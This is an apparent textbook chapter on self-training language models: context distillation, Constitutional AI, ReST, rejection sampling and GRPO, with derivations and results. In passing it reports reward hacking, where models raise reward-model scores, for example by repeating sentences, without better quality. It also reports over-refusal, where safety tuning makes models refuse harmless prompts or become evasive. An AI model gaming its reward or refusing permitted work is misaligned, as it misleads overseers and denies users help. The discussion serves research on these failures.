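A year before Self-Instruct, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) studied how to train a prompt's effects into a model. The prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. It improved the model's behaviour but took up space in the context window and required extra computation for every query.

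Simply fine-tuning on the prompt does something different. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list will be more inclined to count, but it will not expect a new text to begin with 64. Context distillation therefore trains the model to predict, without the prompt, what the original model predicts with it:

$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(X)\big)$$

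Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $C$ is the prompt and $X$ is the text to predict. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the gap between two distributions and is zero only when they match. Written out, the loss is

$$\sum_X \pi_0(X \mid C)\log \pi_0(X \mid C) \;-\; \sum_X \pi_0(X \mid C)\log \pi_\theta(X)$$

The first sum does not depend on $\theta$. The second, with its minus sign, is the SFT loss on text that the original model writes when given the prompt. Sampling with the prompt and fine-tuning without it therefore minimises the same quantity. In practice, Askell and colleagues took $X$ from a large body of existing text and compared the two models' predictions on it.

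Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, give a more general version. The developer provides task inputs $x$ from a distribution $D$, a detailed prompt template $T_{\text{teacher}}$, a shorter one $T_{\text{student}}$, and a function $f$ that selects which part of the output to keep. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid T_{\text{teacher}}(x))}\big[\log \pi_\theta(f(y) \mid T_{\text{student}}(x))\big]$$

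If $f$ keeps only the final answer, the student learns to give the answer without writing out the reasoning. Training on single samples would give noisy gradients, so the researchers compared the teacher's and student's probabilities at each token position. They approximated the teacher's distribution with 100 sampled tokens.

In one experiment, an 11-billion-parameter model scored 43.4 on ten language tasks when the prompt included instructions and examples, and 9.0 when the prompt contained only the input. After distillation it scored 34.7 from the input alone, recovering about three-quarters of the difference with one-eleventh as many tokens. In another experiment, a small model could not add eight-digit numbers directly before distillation. Afterward it did so with 95% accuracy, compared with 93% for its teacher, which wrote out the steps.

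Context distillation needs no filter, because the improvement comes from the added instructions, but developers can use one. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta generated safer answers by putting a safety instruction before the prompt, then fine-tuned the model on those answers without the instruction. Meta used a safety reward model to choose whether to apply the technique to each sample.

### Draft, critique and revision

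In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had the model answer first and then correct itself. They wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without people labeling answers as harmful. They replaced those labels with sixteen written principles, which they called a constitution.

The supervised stage begins with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, using human feedback. It often complies with harmful requests. After it answers one, the researchers show it one of the principles, chosen at random, and ask it to criticise its answer and write a better one. They do this four times, drawing a new principle each time. Finally, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the original requests paired with the revised answers, leaving out the critiques. As in STaR, training restarts from the pretrained model rather than continuing from the fine-tuned version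 that wrote the data.

One request was for advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model's first draft recommended going at a busy time and taking small items without security tags. The first critique was that this gave practical help with a crime. The revision advised against theft and suggested food banks and assistance programmes for anyone who could not afford groceries. The second critique described this answer as perfect. The fourth was that the discussion of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children. The last revision dropped the point that theft is illegal.

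The full dataset contained 182,831 harmful requests. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a model generated the rest. Each request had four revisions, for a total of about 731,000 revised answers. To preserve helpfulness, the researchers added two ordinary answers from the helpful model for each of 135,296 harmless prompts.

Revision replaces the selection step used in STaR. A filter can only choose among existing drafts, so if every draft explains how to steal, it has no good answer to choose. Like STaR's hints, revision can produce a good answer that selection would find only after many attempts. The model then trains on these improved answers, but also on revisions that made the answer worse, because no filter removes them. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the method succeeds only when the revision scores higher than the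 draft. Across a whole dataset, however, it should be enough for revisions to be better on average.

Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, although helpfulness scores fell. Both came from a preference model that Anthropic had trained on human comparisons. Reading the responses showed that the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content and later ones changed little.

In conversations with crowdworkers, the fine-tuned model was more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model. It was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than a model trained on human feedback about both qualities, and it was less helpful than both of those models. The supervised stage mainly prepared the model for a second stage, which used RL to train it on a model's preferences between pairs of answers. The second stage made it significantly more harmless.

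The critiques mattered less than the revisions. They were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the revision improved the answer. When Bai and colleagues asked for a revision without a critique, harmlessness scores fell for small models but barely changed for large ones. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. Work on Claude's training returned to rewritten answers in 2026.

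### Starting from a base model

Constitutional AI needs a model that can already criticise and revise text on request, and training that model took many human labels. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-Align, a method meant to work without such a model. Self-Align turned the base model LLaMA-65b into an assistant called Dromedary with fewer than 300 lines of human-written text, compared with about 77,000 human annotations for InstructGPT.

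The first of its four stages generates tasks with Self-Instruct. To make the tasks more varied, the researchers added 20 prompts on types of questions a model cannot answer reliably, such as those requiring legal expertise or knowledge of future events.

In the second stage, the model answers each question with sixteen principles and five worked examples in its prompt. Before answering, it writes "internal thoughts" about which principles apply. In one of the examples, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. The internal thoughts in that example include the fact that the model's knowledge ends in 2021, and list the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge. The answer then explains the limitation and gives the information the model has. The model therefore uses the principles while writing its answer, rather than to correct it afterwards as in Constitutional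 AI.

The third stage fine-tunes LLaMA on the questions and answers, leaving out the principles, examples and thoughts. This is context distillation, and it removes more than 1,700 tokens of fixed text from every prompt. The resulting model often answered too briefly, and sometimes recited encyclopedia passages without answering the question. The fourth stage uses a new prompt to get detailed answers from this model, then trains the base model on them.

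| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Preferred the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65b | 57% | 53% | 77% |
| Dromedary after stage three | 74% | 57% | 85% |
| Dromedary after stage four | 72% | 61% | 83% |
| ChatGPT | – | – | 87% |

The first two columns come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The third comes from a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in which the model chooses between two answers. After stage three, truthfulness rose by 17 points, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by only 4, so much of the gain apparently came from saying less. Stage four recovered some of the lost information but slightly lowered the scores in the other two columns, a drop that Sun and colleagues call a "verbose tax".

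### Where these pipelines fail

The tasks a model invents cover a narrow range. ROUGE-L compares words rather than meanings, so "Invent some tale featuring puppies" would count as new even if "Write a story about a dog" had already been accepted. Near-duplicates are still a problem in recent work. *VISA* (2026), a pipeline for instructions about images, converts each candidate instruction into a numerical representation of its meaning and keeps the candidate whose nearest neighbour among the accepted instructions is farthest away.

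Generated tasks also tend to be too simple. Self-Instruct's instructions average 16 words. *SEIF* (2026), which trains models on instructions that become harder over time, acknowledges that real requests can be much more complex than its own training data. It cites AgentIF, a benchmark whose instructions average 1,723 words and nearly 12 requirements. Wang and colleagues also expected most gains to come on tasks already common in the pretraining text.

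Errors in generated answers go into the training data. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, replicated Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B, replacing the RL stage with DPO and using GPT-4o to choose between answers. The final model sometimes kept repeating polite closing sentences. Zhang traced this to the supervised stage, where many revisions had ended in repeated emojis. A simple clean-up of the revisions might have prevented it. Zhang concludes that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models, but did not train a larger model for comparison.

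Training for harmlessness also risks making a model evasive, because an assistant that always replied "I don't know" would be harmless. Anthropic's earlier models had become evasive after crowdworkers rewarded such replies, and Bai and colleagues designed Constitutional AI partly to avoid this. The revised answers were rarely evasive, and the ordinary helpful answers in the training data probably also limited the loss of helpfulness.

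The trade-off remained in Zhang's replication. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 71% to 42%, but the average score on a conversation benchmark also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of that decline in the second turn. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes the same trade-off in safety fine-tuning generally, which can block over 95% of unsafe prompts but also makes models refuse harmless ones. Much of that training uses curated refusals, so the problem is not specific to answers that models write themselves.

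Finally, a model's performance with the prompt usually limits what it can learn to do without it. Snell and colleagues describe the teacher's performance as generally an upper bound on the student's. In a comparison by Askell and colleagues, people preferred a prompted model to its distilled version about 53% of the time. But a student can exceed its teacher. The student in the addition experiment did so slightly, and Sun and colleagues report that their fine-tuned model, Dromedary, beat the prompted base model on alignment benchmarks. Training can make a model more consistent at something it does only some of the time with the prompt. It cannot supply facts that the model never learned, and Dromedary still made up information, against its own principles.

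### What later work kept

Researchers still generate tasks from a few examples, though often as a baseline to improve on, as in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026). The other part of Self-Instruct, fine-tuning directly on unchecked answers, has held up less well.

*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) has the model analyse two example instructions and plan a new one before writing it. It then trains Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of better and worse responses, which a reward model picks from 64 attempts at each instruction. The optional filter in the table below samples several responses to each instruction and judges the instruction by the response that a reward model scores lowest. The scores are average win rates on two benchmarks of general instruction following, where Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct scored 27.1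 before this training.

| Source of instructions | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| Planning first | 53.9 | 54.7 |

Without planning, generated instructions were about as useful as those from real users, and slightly less useful after both sets were filtered. Planning affected usefulness more than the source of the instructions did.

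In the mathematics experiments, where answers can be checked directly, Qwen3-4B wrote the problems and answers, and its base version trained on them with RL. Problems and answers written without reasoning gave an average score of 42.7% on four benchmarks. Reasoning through the answers raised this to 49.5%, and reasoning through the problems as well raised it to 53.0%. Yu and colleagues then had the model attempt each problem several more times, and discarded the problem if the most common answer differed from the original one. Only 2,926 of 5,000 problems remained, but the score rose to 57.2%. Reasoning first also helped when the base model generated the data itself.

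Another approach takes part of each example from human writing. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reverses Self-Instruct's usual order. The model writes an instruction that a given web passage could answer, then selects the best pairs for training. Because a person wrote the answer, its content is not limited to what the model already knows. After two rounds, a LLaMA model trained this way outperformed every other non-distilled LLaMA-based model on the Alpaca leaderboard.

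*FineInstructions* (2026) applies a similar idea at the scale of pretraining. It fills 4.3 million instruction templates using pretraining documents to produce about 1.08 billion instructions. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of them. But variety grows slowly. The number of distinct templates used rises with roughly the 0.24 power of the number of documents, so doubling the documents adds only about 18% more templates.

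## ReST and rejection sampling: keeping what a reward model scores highly

Self-Instruct trained on unchecked answers because most requests have no answer key. A reward model trained on human judgements can score any output without one, so developers can sample many outputs and fine-tune on the best. Several research groups did this in 2023, often calling it *rejection sampling*. They differed in how high a score an output needed, whether they kept human data in the mix and how often they sampled again. The score only estimates what people want, so keeping the highest-scoring outputs also selects for outputs that the reward model overrates.

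### Grow and Improve

Gulcehre and colleagues developed ReST on machine translation, where good automatic scoring models already existed. The method starts with a model fine-tuned on human translations and then alternates between two steps:

1. In a *Grow* step, the model writes many translations of each source sentence, and the reward model scores them all. The human translations stay in the pool.
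2. In an *Improve* step, developers fine-tune the model on everything in the pool that scores above a threshold $\tau$. They repeat this several times on the same pool, raising the threshold each time.

With $D_g$ for the pool and $R$ for the reward model's score, each Improve step minimises

$$L_{\text{ReST}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_g}\big[F(x,y;\tau)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad F(x,y;\tau) = \begin{cases}1 & R(x,y) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

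This is the SFT loss with a weight of 1 or 0 on each example. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried more elaborate RL losses, but the plain SFT loss reached the highest reward.

Repeating the Improve step on the same samples saves computation, because sampling uses most of the computation in the loop. If the threshold is above the model's average score, a model that fits the remaining data will score higher on average than before, and a higher threshold can then raise the average again. The ReST paper raised the threshold from 0.7 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each increase leaves less data, and models quickly overfit small datasets, so each step starts from the previous model and uses a lower learning rate. The later steps are also more off-policy, because the model has moved further from the one that generated the samples.

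The human translations are there to stop the model from drifting. If a share $\lambda$ of the pool comes from the sampler $\pi_{\theta'}$ and the rest from the human data $p$, the gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{ReST}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta'}}\big[F\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[F\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]\Big]$$

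The first term starts out as the policy gradient. The second term pulls the model towards human translations, which guards against collapse, the decline that can follow when models train repeatedly on generated text. Human translations must also pass the threshold, so the filter removes poor ones.

The main comparison used IWSLT 2014, a German-to-English dataset, with 100 samples for each source sentence. Online RL keeps sampling from the current model throughout training. The online RL baseline was proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual algorithm for learning from human feedback.

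| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on human translations | 70.9 |
| ReST, one Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| ReST, one Grow and four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps after each | 83.1 |
| Online RL (PPO) | 71.6 |

Almost all of the gain from the first Grow step came from the filter. The second Grow step added 5.3 points but doubled the number of samples to 32 million. PPO had 24 million samples and barely improved on supervised training, so it is probably a weak baseline. PPO also showed signs of *reward hacking*, scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change.

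### When the score rises and quality does not

Human raters then scored translations from 0 to 6. They preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model, but their ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's. They scored one Grow step highest, even though the reward kept rising after the second. They also gave good scores to a version that used an RL loss with a penalty for leaving the original policy, although plain SFT had beaten it on reward.

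Some of this gap would appear even if the reward model's errors were random. Suppose each output's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight outputs raises the average score by 2.0 but the average quality by only 1.0. The rest of the apparent gain is error, because outputs whose errors raise their scores are more likely to be chosen.

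Random errors in the reward model's scores make progress look larger than it is, but quality still improves. Quality can fall when the errors follow a pattern the language model can learn. Gulcehre and colleagues found that repeating a sentence in a translation sometimes raised its score, whatever the quality of the original. They think the reward model had trained mostly on good translations and so gave unreliable scores to poor ones. They also found that its scores generalised worse as the policy moved away from the one that wrote the original samples. They suggest collecting human ratings of the newest model's outputs between Grow steps and using them to update the reward model.

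Meta followed a similar plan for its chat models, updating the reward models as the policy improved. To check for overfitting, it also scored the outputs with a more general reward model trained on open datasets. *Llama 2* reports no divergence between the two sets of scores and suggests that the repeated updates may have prevented it. Still, Llama 2's advantage over ChatGPT was smaller when GPT-4 compared the answers than when Meta's reward models did.

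### ReST-EM: the loop as expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues simplified ReST for problems where a program can check the answer. Their version, ReST-EM, is named after expectation-maximisation (EM), a method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. In ReST-EM, the hidden part is the solution that leads to a correct answer.

For a single prompt, let $J(\theta)$ be the chance that the model's output is correct, as before. The sum in it runs over every possible output, which is far too many to compute. EM introduces a second distribution over outputs, $q$, which puts weight only on correct ones. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

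$$\log J(\theta) = \log \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,F(x,y)}{q(y \mid x)} \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,F(x,y)}{q(y \mid x)} =: B(\theta, q)$$

Because $F$ is 1 wherever $q$ is nonzero, the bound simplifies to $B(\theta,q) = -D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. Each round raises the bound in two steps.

The **E-step** holds the current weights $\theta_t$ fixed and finds the best $q$:

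$$q_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)\,F(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\theta_t}(y' \mid x)\,F(x,y')}$$

This is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. To draw from it, developers sample from the model and discard the failures.

The **M-step** holds $q_{t+1}$ fixed and finds the best weights:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_{t+1}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

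This is SFT on the accepted outputs. After the E-step the bound equals $\log J(\theta_t)$, and the M-step can only raise it, so with expectations taken over the prompts

$$\log J(\theta_{t+1}) \;\ge\; B(\theta_{t+1}, q_{t+1}) \;\ge\; B(\theta_t, q_{t+1}) = \log J(\theta_t)$$

With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, a round therefore never lowers the average log pass rate on the training problems. This guarantee does not extend to new problems, where ReST-EM had difficulty. *BRiTE* (2025), which introduces a later method for training models to reason, traces STaR and the other filtering methods in this section to the same idea.

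The derivation explains two of the design choices. The M-step is defined as the best fit to $q_{t+1}$, regardless of where training starts, so Singh and colleagues can restart from the pretrained model each round. The E-step normalises each prompt separately, which gives every solvable problem the same total weight. Without this normalisation, easy problems would dominate because they produce more correct samples. With 32 samples, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time yields about 29 correct solutions, and one it solves 10% of the time yields about 3. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten per problem, which reduces the imbalance from 9:1 to about 3:1.

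### Gains and overfitting on MATH and APPS

Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM with Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 training problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. They drew 32 samples per MATH problem and 64 per APPS problem. Test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.9 points for a smaller model and 6.3 for the largest, PaLM 2-L. On APPS the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. The model's own solutions were better training data than human-written ones, even when both training sets had only one solution per problem. The researchers suggest this is because the model's own solutions are closer to what it would normally write.

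Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but test accuracy did not. On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round. The second round on APPS made the model worse on both the APPS test set and HumanEval, another coding benchmark. Singh and colleagues blame overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH.

More rounds helped on MATH. PaLM 2-L reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. Later rounds sample from a better model, which can solve problems the first one could not. The fine-tuned model also had a higher pass@k (the share of problems solved in at least one of $k$ attempts) at every $k$ tested, although repeated rounds can reduce the variety of a model's answers.

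ReST continues training the previous round's model. Restarting from the pretrained model instead made little difference on APPS but gave substantially better results on HumanEval. In early experiments, Singh and colleagues tried STaR's hints, but these produced many more solutions that reached the correct answer through incorrect reasoning, so ReST-EM leaves them out.

### RAFT, RFT and Llama 2

The other early versions change the selection rule, the starting point or the number of rounds.

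| Method | What it keeps | Training starts from | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReST | Everything above a rising threshold, plus human data | Latest model | 1–2 |
| ReST-EM | Up to ten correct solutions per problem | Pretrained model | Up to 3 |
| RAFT | The highest-scoring of $K$ outputs per prompt | Latest model | About 10–18 |
| RFT | Distinct correct solutions, plus human data | Pretrained model | 1 |
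| Llama 2 | The highest-scoring of $K$ outputs per prompt | Base model | Several |

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong et al., 2023) ranks the $K$ outputs for each prompt and keeps the best one, instead of setting a threshold. The scale of the scores therefore doesn't matter, and every prompt gives exactly one training example. But when all $K$ outputs are bad, RAFT trains on the least bad one, whereas a threshold would drop the prompt.

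The researchers tested RAFT with LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Supervised training gave an average reward of 0.77, PPO reached 2.08 and RAFT with $K = 32$ reached 2.29. A PPO run with a weaker penalty for leaving the original model reached 2.16, but its text was less fluent. People compared RAFT with the first PPO model on 100 prompts and preferred RAFT on 66 and PPO on 14. Against the second PPO model, RAFT led by only 44 to 32. The comparison somewhat favours RAFT because memory limits forced the researchers to train PPO with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, while RAFT trained the whole model. RAFT needs less memory because it can load one model at a time, whereas PPO typically needs four at once.

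Increasing $K$ raised the reward, but with diminishing returns. At a slightly lower sampling temperature, the reward was 2.18 with 8 outputs per prompt, 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32.

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) use a single round of sampling and filtering, which they call rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). They first fine-tune a model on the human solutions in GSM8K, then sample 100 solutions to each training question. For each question, they keep one correct solution per distinct list of equations and add these to the human data.

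RFT raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B from 35.9% to 41.7% and of LLaMA-13B from 43.0% to 49.1%, but LLaMA-33B stayed at about 54.5%. The 33B model produced more correct samples per question than the 7B model (89 compared with 53) but fewer distinct solutions (2.8 compared with 5.3). Most of its correct samples were repeats, so they added little to the training data. Pooling solutions from several models raised LLaMA-7B to 49.3%, although that gain is partly distillation from larger models. Singh and colleagues did not find that larger models benefited less on their harder benchmarks.

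Meta used rejection sampling alone up to the fourth version of Llama 2's chat model, then ran PPO on the resulting model. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples, and the smaller models trained on its outputs, so for them the procedure was distillation. The best sampling temperature changed during training, so Meta had to keep readjusting it. For the RL-trained model, it was 1.2 to 1.3 when drawing between 10 and 100 outputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same selection rule, with 10 to 30 outputs per prompt. The samples usually came from the best model of the previous round or the best one for a particular skill.

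### How far best-of-N can move a model

Choosing the best of $N$ samples also limits how far the target distribution can move from the model that wrote them. Rank all possible outputs to a prompt by score, and let $u$ be the share of the model's outputs that score no higher than a given one. For an ordinary sample, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ samples it has density $N u^{N-1}$, so the divergence from the original model is

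$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N = 8$, the divergence is $2.08 - 0.875 = 1.20$ nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Selection therefore makes a chosen output about 3.3 times as probable as before, on a geometric average. For $N = 32$, the divergence is 2.50 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is accurate when every output is so unlikely that the $N$ samples rarely repeat. If a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence is 0.67 nats for $N = 8$ and cannot exceed 0.69 for any $N$. They also showed that the selected output beats an ordinary sample at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, which is 89% for $N = 8$ and 97%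 for $N = 32$. Going from 8 to 32 samples therefore raises the limit on the win rate by 8 points and roughly doubles the bound on divergence.

A correctness filter sets no fixed limit on how far the target distribution can diverge from the model that generated the outputs. If a share $a$ of the outputs passes, the divergence is $-\log a$, which is 0.78 nats when 46% pass and 6.9 nats when one in 1,000 passes. The filter therefore moves the target furthest on the hardest problems. Best-of-$N$ has the same limit for every prompt, but that limit holds only within a single round. Two perfectly fitted rounds of best-of-8 are equivalent to one round of best-of-64, for which the limit is 3.17 nats.

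Best-of-$N$ also resembles RL with a penalty for leaving the original model. Classical rejection sampling can sample exactly from the optimal policy for this kind of RL by accepting each output with probability $\exp((R - R_{\max})/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, but it rejects nearly everything when $\alpha$ is small. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) shows that always keeping a fixed fraction, as best-of-$N$ does, still solves the same kind of problem with a reshaped reward. In the case above, the reshaped reward is $\log u$ and the penalty has strength $1/(N-1)$. Under this reward, the best output is only slightly better than one at the 99th percentile, even if the reward model scored it far higher. This offers some protection against a few absurdly high scores, but none against a reward model that ranks outputs wrongly.

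### What online RL gains from failures

All of these methods discard failed outputs. The online algorithm that researchers now most often compare them with is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became popular after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO samples a group of $n$ answers to each prompt and weights answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, by

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

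Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. If two of eight answers are correct and rewards are 1 or 0, each correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the wrong answers less likely, whereas filtering would discard them. A correct answer gets more weight when correct answers are rarer, with 2.65 if it is the only one in the group and 0.38 if seven of the eight are correct. When all the answers are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the prompt has no effect.

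These differences can matter surprisingly little. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared the methods using about 860,000 math problems and drew new samples at every iteration. Their RAFT++ adds importance weights to RAFT and limits their size. The scores are average accuracy in percent over three benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
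|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT nearly matched PPO on the Qwen model, and RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models. The limit on the importance weights was essential, because without it, importance weighting did worse than no weighting. This fits the high variance of importance weights when the model moves away from the version that generated the samples.

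RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, then slowed at about iteration 100, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues trace this to entropy, which fell much faster when the model trained only on successes, so the model explored less. When they loosened the upper limit on the importance weights, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ improved more in the later stages.

Training on wrong answers can also do harm. Reinforce, which here gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, did worse than RAFT on the LLaMA model. Removing the prompts on which every answer was wrong produced the largest improvement. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, added little. The researchers conclude that much of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes from ignoring prompts with no correct answers.

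More recently, Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap when the samples came from the base model and training used few problems. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic counting task, with at most 100 problems and a program to check the answers. RFT drew 192 answers per problem in a single round and trained only on the correct ones, while GRPO drew new samples at each of 300 steps. The third row uses the 73 "mixed" problems, which the base model solved in some but not all of eight attempts.

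| Training problems | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |

The base model scored 67.3%, so a single round of RFT hardly changed its accuracy, even though Chaudhry tried nine training configurations for each set of problems and kept the best. GRPO used one existing recipe with no search over configurations. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems, where the base model scored 29%, the RFT models 23–30% and the GRPO models 41–58%. RFT had little hard material to learn from, since only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples in the mixed set came from hard problems and five problems had no correct sample.

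Chaudhry then ran three rounds of RFT on the 73 problems, each sampling from the latest model. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points between RFT and GRPO. That gain is not much larger than the 2.3 points by which the same model's results could change on a different machine. Chaudhry also did not separate the effects of learning from failures, sampling more often, a higher learning rate and more samples. Unlike ReST-EM, the RFT version had no limit on solutions per problem, and such a limit might have helped on the hard problems.

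The two studies are compatible. Xiong and colleagues' RAFT is close to on-policy, because it draws new samples for every batch, and it rarely has to reuse a problem. Chaudhry's single-round RFT trains for several passes over a fixed set of base-model samples. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) identifies the same two drawbacks in theory. Fine-tuning on filtered base-model samples has a sensible target, the base model restricted to correct answers. But the pool is finite, so the model can overfit it, and the base model wastes more samples on failures than an improved model would. Discarding failures therefore appears to do little harm early in training when samples are fresh and problems are plentiful. It is less clear how much harm it does when the samples are old, because no experiment here varies only their age.

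### Its place in current training recipes

Several recipes from 2026 use rejection sampling alongside RL, sometimes to prepare a model for the RL stage. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which describes a system that writes weather reports, compares rejection sampling, RL, and the two in sequence on questions with checkable answers. The filter requires a correct answer and a call to the right tool. It keeps at most two outputs per question, preferring those with fewer errors and then fewer turns. The 4-billion-parameter model met both requirements in 32% of attempts and the 27-billion-parameter model in 55%, so the smaller model had less data to train on.

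How much rejection sampling before DPO helps may depend on how capable the model already is. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested DPO without the rejection-sampling stage that normally came before it. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 37.1% without that stage and 42.8% with it. For a 27-billion-parameter model that already scored 79.0%, the difference was 0.8 points.

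Rejection sampling can also follow RL, turning what a model has learned into a clean dataset. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes recipes that sample from a model once RL has converged, filter the outputs and mix them with other data, often for a total of around 800,000 examples. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical agents, uses this step between two RL stages. The RL-trained model writes four solutions to each question, and the filter keeps correct ones, favouring questions on which all four agree. The developers then train a new copy of the pretrained model on these solutions and start the second RL stage from that copy. One reason they give is that RL improves reasoning, but using it to extend that reasoning to more questions takes a lot of resources.

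Fine-tuning on filtered outputs can also combine several models into one. *MintAct* (2026), which builds an agent that operates phones, computers and websites, trains a separate RL specialist for each domain. A judge model filters the specialists' outputs, and a single model trains on the successful ones from all domains.

Rejecting a whole trajectory for one mistake is wasteful when tasks are long. If a task has ten parts and the model completes each with probability 0.8, only 11% of trajectories succeed. *WEFT* (2026), a training system for agents that use tools, checks each part separately. When one fails, it restores the earlier state and retries only that part. In this example, one retry per part would raise the success rate to 66%. In WEFT a teacher model writes the trajectories, but the same method would work for self-training.

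Some recipes rely mostly on RL. *Rufus-Air* (2026) starts with SFT, followed by seven RL stages that range from mathematical reasoning to general conversation. Its developers describe SFT as setting the baseline that RL improves on. By contrast, *WHALE* (2026), a method that improves a model together with the software around it, uses rejection sampling for all of its weight updates. It samples from a recent copy of the model, keeps the outputs that a verifier accepts and trains only on the tokens the model wrote, excluding tool results.

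## What repeated rounds do to diversity

Repeated rounds of self-training tend to make a model's outputs more alike, and selection and sampling loss both contribute. Under selection, outputs that pass the filter more often take over round by round, as in the three-style example. This would happen even with unlimited samples. Sampling loss occurs because each round trains on a finite sample, so rare outputs disappear. It can happen without a filter, and it removes good outputs as readily as bad ones.

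### How a finite sample loses rare outputs

Suppose a model uses a certain approach in 1% of its answers to a problem. The chance that 100 samples contain no example of it is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. With 32 samples the chance is 72%, and with four it is 96%. If the approach is missing from the samples, fine-tuning raises the probability of other answers at its expense, which makes it rarer and more likely to be missing in the next round.

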